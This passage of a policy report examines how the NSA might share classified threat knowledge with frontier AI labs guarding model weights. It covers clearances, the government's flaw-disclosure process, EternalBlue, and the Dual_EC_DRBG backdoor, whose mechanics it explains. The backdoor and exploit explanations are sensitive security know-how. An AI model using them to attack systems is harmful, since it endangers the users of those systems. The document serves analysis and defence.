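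| Hold a Top Secret clearance after about eight months | 8 | One case is still open and one engineer has left |
| Have been read in to one SCI compartment | 3 | The agency limits the compartment to three |

Sponsored positions are a tighter limit here than citizenship. If three quarters of the engineers were citizens, 36 would agree to apply, but only ten would have sponsored positions. Under the rules, companies should request clearances only for people who need them, and not build up a reserve. The choice of those ten therefore matters, because if the laboratory picked its most available staff, the three people read in to the compartment might not include anyone with permission to change the storage system.

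Suppose the NSA then has three findings that bear on the laboratory's weights. The classifications are again assumed.

| Finding | Classification | Who may learn it | What the laboratory can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile internet address | Secret at first, then released as unclassified | All 60 engineers and the security team | Block it and search the logs that day |
| A flaw in the accelerators' driver | Top Secret | Up to 8 engineers | Make a broader change, or ask the NSA to tell the chip maker |
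| A technique for collecting signals from the building | Top Secret/SCI | 3 engineers | Install general shielding without explaining why |

The laboratory can act on the address quickly only because the NSA sanitised it. If the address had stayed Secret, eight engineers could have known it, but entering it into the ordinary firewall would have put classified information on an unapproved system.

The driver flaw is harder to deal with. If the model servers don't need the vulnerable command, the laboratory can block it along with many others. If they do need it, as the Pixel phone's media process needed its video driver, the eight engineers know about a flaw that they can't block. They could move the most valuable weights off the affected machines, but they would have to give everyone else a reason that didn't reveal the flaw.

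The collection technique could be the most useful finding of the three and the hardest to use directly. If a foreign service could read data from faint signals in one narrow band of frequencies, a filter built for that band would reveal to its builder which frequencies mattered. The laboratory could instead shield the whole range to the 100 decibels in the public specification, which would reveal nothing unusual to the builders but would cost more. The three engineers would know that the extra money was well spent but couldn't say so to the people who had to approve it.

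An unclassified NSA recommendation of that figure would be nearly as useful as their three clearances, except in unusual cases such as judging whether an existing room was good enough to keep.

### What access AI companies already have

Several frontier AI companies are already well established in the classified system. Anthropic was the first to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In a 2026 court filing, Anthropic said that the government had consistently given its staff the clearances they needed, and that Anthropic had worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

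In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, reported that all four could receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats" to help them develop technology for the military. The companies would brief the department in return, and Google's briefings, in both classified and unclassified settings, were to cover adversaries' use of AI.

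The department announced a wider group of companies on 1 May 2026. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counted eight companies, including Oracle, and quoted an official who said some formal contracts were still to come. The systems are to run on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which is generally understood to cover more sensitive work. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that Nvidia and Reflection were new to classified work, while Amazon and Microsoft had done it for years.

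OpenAI has given the most detail about its cleared staff. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it promised cleared engineers to work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers. Its job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that handles clearances, briefings and requests for access, and asks for someone who can manage a "high-volume operational queue". That suggests OpenAI has more than a handful of cleared staff, but no frontier AI company appears to have published a count.

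These arrangements mainly help the government use AI. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its agreement did not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new one. Its cleared engineers therefore have a need to know about the military's use of ChatGPT, but perhaps not about what the NSA has learned about people who want to steal OpenAI's weights. Their clearances still save time, because officials can add a new need to know without another background investigation.

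Access also depends on staying on good terms with the sponsor. In March 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal court in California set aside the designation under one law in August, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

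The June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. Without an exception, a company that lost its only classified contract could lose its reason to hold a clearance. DCSA could then end the clearance and require the company to return or dispose of all its classified material.

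### Objections from inside the companies

Many of the people who build frontier models are foreign nationals. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, though this includes Americans who had studied overseas and immigrants who had become citizens. Still, a company that gave its most important security work only to cleared staff would shut out many of its best people, and some might leave for foreign competitors.

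One reply is that few people need clearances. In the worked example, 50 of the 60 storage engineers never enter the clearance process but can carry out any fix that the agency has approved for ordinary use. The company can also vet its own staff in proportion to their access, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. Just Security proposes judging people on their contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone, as US arms-export rules already allow in some cases.

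This reply is convincing for most jobs, but weaker for the storage team's senior engineers. If a foreign national designed the system, someone else has to receive the classified warning about it, and may understand it less well. The laboratory should make sure at least two of its sponsored engineers know each critical system thoroughly.

Some employees object to classified work. Before the May announcement, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse it, partly because secrecy could hide harmful uses from them. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported that at least two senior people resigned from OpenAI after its classified deal, citing values and principles. An agreement limited to defending the company's own systems would avoid the uses the Google employees feared, but that limit is harder to keep if the only available sponsor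 wants an AI model in exchange.

Another worry is that the government might start to treat a company's own research as secret. Executive Order 13526 offers some protection because it covers only information that the government owns, controls or had produced. It also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. But work done under a classified contract doesn't have the same protection. Other laws let the government restrict private work directly, for example by ordering an inventor to keep a patent application secret.

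RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that export controls give the US government leverage over any AI company that makes its capabilities too widely available to the public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

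That episode didn't depend on anyone's clearance. Refusing clearances would give a company little protection, because it would still be exposed to export controls. Clearances do create a smaller risk. If a cleared researcher later has an idea that resembles something in a secret report, it may be hard to prove where the idea came from. The company should keep dated records of its research plans from before each briefing and agree in advance who will settle a dispute. It could also choose cleared engineers who don't publish research in the same field.

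### Signs that clearances aren't helping

A rising number of cleared employees mostly shows that paperwork is moving. Several things suggest that defensive knowledge isn't moving with it:

- Most of the cleared staff work in government sales or policy, and nobody who can change the weight storage is among them.
- Engineers have had clearances for six months but no briefing about the company's own systems.
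- Briefings end without an unclassified instruction, and requests for one go unanswered.
- The company has made its fixes on the classified copy of a model and left the master copy alone.
- Cleared staff can read reports only in another city, and the visitor log shows that they rarely go.
- Colleagues have stopped asking the cleared engineers for advice, because the answer is usually that they can't discuss it.

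The laboratory can keep an unclassified log of when each briefing took place, when any instruction was approved for ordinary use, and when someone carried it out. It should ask the agency to check that the log reveals nothing classified. An inspector with the right clearance could then compare the log with the secret reports from ten briefings. If most of the reports contained a practical warning that never reached the people running the servers, the problem would be how the agency releases instructions, and clearing more engineers wouldn't fix it.

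## Judging what the agency withholds and whether to trust what it gives

When the NSA finds an unknown flaw in a commercial product, it has to choose between reporting it and using it for spying, because foreign targets can also install the maker's fix. A company that takes the agency's help has reason to be careful, because the agency may not disclose a flaw it knows of in the company's equipment, and some of its advice may serve its spying better than the company's defence.

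A company can't directly check what the NSA is withholding or whether what it shares is trustworthy. But the government has published its rules for handling security flaws, and enough is public about several old cases to compare what the agency did with what resulted.

### How the government decides which flaws to report

Officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to weigh each flaw. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, agencies didn't follow it for the first three years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said the NSA reviewed its own discoveries during that time but did not pass them to the National Security Council.

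The current rules date from 15 November 2017, when the White House published the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). A group called the Shadow Brokers had by then leaked a collection of secret NSA attack tools, which led to demands for more openness, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported. Under the charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

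1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it.
2. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
4. If they can't settle the matter among themselves, the Equities Review Board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes.
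5. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks again each year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting the flaw.

The board has ten members: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and companies and the public have no seats.

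The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable" and "overriding" interest in using the flaw. Its criteria fall into four groups:

- **Defence.** How many people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether the maker would issue a fix that users would install.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** How much the flaw helps, and whether the government has another way to get the same result.
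- **Business.** How companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- **Foreign relations.** How allies and other countries would react.

The charter sets no weights, so two careful boards could reach different decisions about the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to work out how many medical devices or banking machines contain a faulty piece of its code.

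The defence criteria could work against an AI company. A flaw in the driver for AI accelerators affects far fewer organisations than a flaw in Windows, and it would be valuable for spying because foreign AI developers use the same chips. A board that mostly counted users might keep such a flaw secret, even though the few affected machines include those that hold the most valuable American model weights. The Commerce Department or Homeland Security could point this out on the board if someone had explained it to them beforehand.

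The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations from the board's review, although the agency concerned must report them to the board's chair. Zero Day gives the examples of flaws bought from a seller under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws supplied by a foreign government under a similar understanding. The charter also doesn't count a badly configured system, or a product designed without security features, as a vulnerability. If the NSA noticed that AI companies commonly leave a management port open, the process would not require it to tell anyone.

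### Thirty-nine disclosures

The only official count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports 39 flaws disclosed to makers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new that year, and the board had kept the other ten secret in at least one earlier year. Nobody knows how many the makers fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't track it.

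Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that held in 2023, the board reviewed about 32 new flaws and kept about three. These counts don't show whether the process favours defence, because the 90 per cent figure leaves out every exempt flaw, and three good flaws in widely used products could be more useful to a spy than the 29 the board disclosed.

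The law doesn't help much either. Congress requires an annual report, but a president can rewrite the disclosure process as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a cyber-policy scholar at Columbia University, told Zero Day that the Trump administration might make keeping flaws secret the default.

The ten older flaws show the main danger of waiting, which is that someone else may find the same flaw. In 2017 RAND studied a collection of unpublished flaws, which survived for about seven years on average. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them each year. At that rate, there is about a one-in-three chance that someone else will find and disclose a flaw kept for seven years.

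AI has probably made that estimate out of date. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described a researcher who reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In November, Google Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened the time they give makers to fix a flaw before publishing it, partly because rediscovery has become more common, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic now allows 30 days for serious flaws, down from 90, and Project Zero will reach 30 days in January 2028.

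An annual review made sense when flaws lasted for years. If others had a 10 per cent chance of finding a given flaw each month, the chance that someone would find it before the board's first yearly review would be about 72 per cent. In *After the Flood*, Daniel and Healey (2026) argued that the process must change because of the coming flood of AI-found flaws.

### Two Windows flaws with opposite histories

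EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in SMBv1, an old Windows file-sharing protocol. When Windows converted a list of file attributes from one format to another, it miscalculated how much memory the new list needed. An attacker could send a list built to overflow into nearby memory and use the overflow to run code in the Windows kernel, without logging in or getting the victim to click on anything.

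Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malware that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. In June, NotPetya, an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia's military, used the same flaw. The White House put its cost at more than $10 billion.

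If the officials' dates are right, the agency acquired the flaw around 2012 or earlier, when it was still reviewing its own discoveries without the wider board. A working review process might have led to a different decision, but outsiders can't know.

**The certificate flaw of January 2020** had a better outcome. Windows uses certificates to check that a website or program is genuine. A trusted authority signs each certificate, and many authorities use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the public key is a point on a curve. The authority gets its public key by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. Working backwards from the public key to the secret number is infeasible.

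Windows 10 checked that a certificate carried the trusted authority's public key, but not that it used the authority's starting point. A forger could present the authority's public key as his own starting point, which made the secret number 1 and let him sign anything in the authority's name. He could then pass off malicious software as a genuine update, or a fake website as a bank's.

The NSA reported the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 January 2020, when it had seen no attacks. Contrary to its usual practice, the agency let Microsoft credit it by name. It also published its own advice on detecting forged certificates. Outside researchers built working forgeries within days of the announcement, so companies that delayed the update were exposed. It is unclear how long the agency had known about the flaw.

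Both flaws were in Windows, so the number of users doesn't explain the difference. EternalBlue gave a spy complete control of a remote machine. To use the certificate flaw, a spy had to get a forged file onto the target's computer or intercept its network connection. The certificate flaw also threatened the software updates that the government's own machines depend on. The agency may also have become more willing to disclose flaws after the damage EternalBlue caused in 2017. Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

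A company could have protected itself from both attacks by updating promptly. WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. But during the years when the agency kept the flaw secret, Microsoft's customers and the makers of their security products could have done little about EternalBlue except turn off the old protocol.

### Three designs the agency influenced

Bad advice can add a new weakness to a product, whereas keeping a flaw secret leaves an existing one in place. The best evidence on whether to trust the NSA's advice comes from cryptography, because outsiders have spent decades examining the results.

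IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data after the NSA had reviewed it. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, and much of its strength comes from eight small tables called S-boxes, which replace each group of six bits with four bits. Neither IBM nor the agency would fully explain how they had chosen the numbers in the tables, and critics suspected a hidden weakness.

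Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher's rounds. Breaking the full DES this way took about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages, too many to be practical, but small changes to the S-boxes made the cipher much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, explained that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. IBM had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The unexplained S-boxes therefore protected DES's users against the attack for more than a decade before it became public.

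But a declassified NSA history records that the agency wanted to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and settled for 56. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The academic cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. With a 64-bit key, the same search would have taken 256 times as long, or about 20 months. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

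**Dual_EC_DRBG.** Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. In 2006 NIST published four approved ways to generate them, and the NSA had supplied one, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, whose values came from the agency without an explanation. The generator holds a secret number *s* and works like this:

1. It adds *Q* to itself *s* times, which gives the point *sQ*. It outputs that point's horizontal coordinate, leaving off the first 16 bits.
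2. It adds *P* to itself *s* times and takes the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how the two points are related. But suppose that whoever chose them knows a number *e* for which *P = eQ*. That person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which yields a short list of candidates for *sQ*. Multiplying the right one by *e* gives

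*e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP*

The horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. The attacker checks the candidates against a little more output and can then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. NIST kept the design in its standard for another six years. In September 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents said that the NSA had worked to weaken a standard. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and removed it the following year. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software kit. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

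Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA holds *e*. There is strong circumstantial evidence that it does, since the agency chose the points and promoted a generator much slower than the alternatives. The agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that its failure to drop the design after the 2007 warning was regrettable, but he did not admit to a back door.

Others could also exploit the design. In December 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on some of its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with a *Q* that Juniper had picked, and an intruder had replaced it. Anyone who knew the new relation could decrypt traffic that companies thought was private. The hypothetical laboratory's Juniper firewalls would run a different operating system.

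The NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers, in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden disclosures. Both were meant for small devices, Simon for chips and Speck for software. Speck is simple. Each round rotates one half of the data, adds the other half, mixes in part of the key, then rotates the second half and combines it with the first.

The agency asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt its Simon and Speck ciphers. Experts from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency first offered to withdraw the weaker versions and in 2017 released notes on its design choices. Some delegates still found its answers inadequate, and in April 2018 the committee rejected the remaining versions. Another ISO group approved both ciphers for radio-frequency tags later that year.

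Outside researchers have published dozens of analyses of Simon and Speck, two ciphers the NSA designed. The best attacks break only versions with fewer rounds than the full ciphers, and no one has found a back door. The ISO committee may have rejected two good designs, but it lost little because other ciphers were available. Google had Speck added to the Linux kernel in 2018 for use on cheap phones, then chose another method, and the kernel developers removed Speck within months. People were also suspicious of the NSA's SELinux, but it was already in the kernel and had outside maintainers.

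These cases don't show that the agency's advice is always good or always bad. Its advice on DES included an improvement and a damaging compromise, and outsiders could see only the compromise at the time. Outsiders found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year of its publication, but many organisations ignored their warnings.

### Whether one agency should do both jobs

People who want to keep spying and protection in one agency argue that each helps the other. Code-breakers know which ciphers fail, and analysts looking for flaws to exploit also find some worth reporting, as with the certificate flaw. Rob Joyce, the White House official who oversaw the 2017 charter, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (reprinted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*,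 2017).

The agency also depends on the same commercial software as everyone else, so it has its own reasons to want that software's flaws repaired. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported that an internal NSA communications system went down in November 2026 while staff were installing fixes for a flaw that researchers had found with heavy help from AI.

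In December 2013, President Obama's review group on surveillance, whose five members included a former acting director of the CIA, recommended making the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group thought that the defensive mission conflicted with the offensive one, and that companies would trust an agency that did no spying. It also recommended that the government stop doing anything to undermine encryption standards, and normally get previously unknown flaws fixed quickly. Obama didn't create the separate agency, and the 2016 reorganisation merged the directorate with the spying side.

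The obvious weakness of a separate agency is that it would lose direct access to signals intelligence and have to ask the NSA for it, and the NSA could refuse. The United States already has a civilian cyber defense agency, CISA, which has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the current Trump administration. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the "Super Intelligence Force" when the president announced it in October 2026 to coordinate dealings with AI companies.

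Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, but has its own name, public offices and chief executive. Under the process GCHQ published in 2018 for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that hears difficult cases. In May 2019 Microsoft credited the NCSC with reporting BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread from machine to machine, much as EternalBlue did. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center has a similar public role, but its head has no comparable say over which flaws the American government keeps secret.

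Critics of the British model note that the NCSC's staff still work for GCHQ, a spy agency, so a company has to take the separation between the two on trust. Supporters can point to BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that the NCSC reported to Microsoft. But one case doesn't show what GCHQ has kept, and the British government doesn't publish how many flaws it withholds.

The disagreement over separating the defensive side from the NSA is largely about what companies need. If they need warnings about attackers, a split would hurt them, because the warnings come from spying. If they need standards and product requirements, a split would do them little harm and would remove the reason to suspect what they receive. A frontier AI company needs both, so giving the defensive side more power inside the NSA looks more useful to it than a new agency. The best change would be to give the head of the defensive side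 a formal right to appeal any decision to keep a flaw secret. That wouldn't have prevented Dual_EC_DRBG, which came out of the agency's work on standards.

### Examiner and customer of the AI companies

AI companies face a further conflict. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not create a licence or approval requirement.

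The NSA also wants the models for its own use. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't name the companies. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos on defences around US military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

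So the same agency may examine a company's model, use it for spying, and advise the company on guarding its weights. These roles could pull against each other in several ways:

- **The threshold.** A lower threshold would bring more models into the early-access programme, which would suit an agency that wants to try them. The developer can't check whether the line is in the right place.
- **The examination.** An agency with 30 days of access to a model that is good at finding flaws could search commercial software with it before the software's makers get the same chance.
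- **Frankness.** A company that tells the agency about a weakness in its security is also telling a customer, who may have a contract to award or a low opinion of the company's usage limits.
- **Secrecy about theft.** An agency that exploits a foreign network to watch for stolen weights might wait before warning the victim, so as to protect its access.

The order gives developers some protection by requiring that access come with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and by letting them decline to take part. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, objected, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they may not know in advance whether a model will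 qualify, and that a voluntary programme can become an expected standard once enough companies join.

There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because a published test would show adversaries which hacking techniques the government can recognise, and developers could train their models to score well on it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted the point about adversaries but noted that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Even a developer's own engineers may need clearances to see the results.

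De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed following the example of export controls, for which the government has long published simple limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could publish a rough measure of capability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret. Developers would then at least know when to expect a review. Instead, the White House announced in early August that its AI framework was finished and declined to disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

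The government's other evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and neither sells to nor buys from the intelligence agencies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test models before release (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). In June, after press reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the center's work continue alongside the NSA's. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise, so his concern was losing a public source of results.

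Capable models also strain the process for handling flaws. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers in the spring of 2026, and a board that disclosed 39 in a year can't debate thousands one at a time. Executive Order 14409 created a separate clearinghouse, since named Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage. It checks reports of AI-found flaws, removes duplicates and passes them to vendors through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said that the government had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

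The order doesn't settle whether the NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, may use a flaw that a company reports there before the product's maker has fixed it. It is also unclear whether the agency must submit flaws it finds with a company's model to the equities board, because the charter exempts some flaws covered by partner agreements, and an access agreement with an AI company might count as one. The AI company should get written answers to both questions before it hands over a model.

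### Checks a company can run

No test will reveal a flaw that the NSA is keeping to itself. The best a company can do is arrange its systems so that one unknown flaw isn't enough, with two suppliers for the encryption and an isolated network for the weights. It has more power over advice, because it can decide whether to follow it. These checks would have helped in the cryptographic cases:

- **Ask for a reason that the company can publish.** The agency may refuse to explain a number because the explanation is classified, as it was with the S-boxes. The company should then treat the advice as unproven.
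- **Have someone else build it.** Outside engineers should be able to write their own version from the published description and get the same results. This exposes errors and hidden code, but it would not have exposed Dual_EC_DRBG, which behaved exactly as published.
- **Reject constants that nobody can account for.** The NSA designed the SHA-256 hash function, and took its constants from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers, so that anyone can recalculate them. A designer has little room to hide a trick in such numbers.
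- **Find a second source.** The source should have reached the same conclusion without relying on the NSA, which rules out a vendor that is repeating the agency's guidance.

| Check | DES | Dual_EC_DRBG | Simon and Speck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reason | None for the S-boxes until the 1990s | None for the two points | Notes in 2017, four years late |
| Independent version | Possible, found no trick | Possible, but couldn't reveal *e* | Possible, found no trick |
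| Explained constants | Failed, a false alarm | Failed, a real warning | Mostly passed |
| Second source | Few public ciphers in 1977 | Three other generators in the same standard | Several established ciphers |

The check on constants would have wrongly rejected the DES S-boxes. That mistake would have been serious in 1977, when there were few alternatives, but would matter little today. A company with good alternatives can occasionally turn down sound advice without much harm.

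The company can also combine a method the agency recommends with another one. If it mixes the output of two independent random-number generators, an attacker has to predict both. It can also pair ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve key-agreement method. The NSA doesn't require this, but the pairing protects the company's traffic if someone finds a flaw in either method.

Advice to remove a protection, shorten a key or replace a working product deserves much more scrutiny than advice to add something. If the agency wrongly told the laboratory that its accelerator rooms needed the full 100 decibels of shielding, the laboratory would waste money, but wrongly telling it that 60 was enough could expose the weights. Before building to the lower figure, the laboratory should ask an independent testing firm to measure what leaks out. Advice to add a sealed device or a program with administrator access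 also needs close scrutiny, because it brings in code that the laboratory can't inspect.

The company can ask CAISI or a private evaluator to run a separate hacking test on its model. If the NSA labels the model a covered frontier model but the other test finds little hacking ability, the company has grounds to ask for an explanation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith" in such decisions.

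A congressional committee can see more than any company can. It should ask how many flaws in AI accelerators and the software that runs them the equities board reviewed, how many it kept secret, how many were exempt from review, and how long the oldest has stayed secret. It should also ask whether anyone on the board represented the companies that hold model weights.

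## Agreeing terms between the agency and a frontier AI company

Neither the NSA nor an AI company can compel the other to cooperate on commercial systems, so they need an agreement on what each will share, what the other may do with it and how either can leave. In June 2026 President Trump told officials to develop such partnerships, but as of early December none appears to be public.

A company has good reason to care about how the terms are worded. Because of its disputes with the government in 2026, Anthropic lost contracts and some NSA staff lost access to the company's strongest model.

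### The partnerships President Trump ordered

Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 October 2026 for these partnerships. The help may include:

- threat intelligence
- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't do alone
- physical and cyber protection for data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors

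The partnerships are also meant to counter distillation, in which an outsider asks a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. DiMolfetta reported that in April the White House had accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale".

Officials may have acted without announcing it, because they don't have to publish what they sign, and months of talks could satisfy an order to "develop" partnerships. The memorandum provides no money of its own, since section 7 makes everything depend on funding from Congress. A classified annex was due in early September, and outsiders can't tell whether it deals with partnerships.

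The arrangement in section 4(c) is separate from the voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* describes that accord, which covers the monitoring and auditing of advanced models. Officials met the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Those controls are mainly meant to stop models from misbehaving, so a company could meet both deadlines without learning anything new about protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

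The voluntary testing programme under Executive Order 14409 is also separate, and in it companies provide models to the government. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) also described work on safety measures that neither side had disclosed.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the partnerships as part of a bargain. In his part of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, he argues that the government can't build frontier models itself, so it offers companies contracts and security help, and threatens to end the contracts of those that keep control over models the government uses. If he is right, a company that asks only for help should expect officials to want something in return.

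### What Congress has asked the NSA to write

U.S. Representative Darin LaHood's bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would require the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on preventing theft. Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young followed with a similar bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. Congress passed neither as a separate law but included a shorter version in the annual defence act as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

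| | House bill, H.R. 3919 | Senate bill, S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced 11 June 2025 | Introduced 19 November 2025 | Law since 18 December 2025 |
| Public part | General guidelines and good practice | Detailed good practice | The NSA's director decides |
| Secret part | Methods and intelligence assessments, if needed | Optional annex, plus material for briefing service providers | The director decides |
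| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Study of government-built AI | Yes | No | No |

AGORA, a database of AI legislation, listed both bills as proposed when it copied them in January and February 2026, and neither appears to have passed since. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

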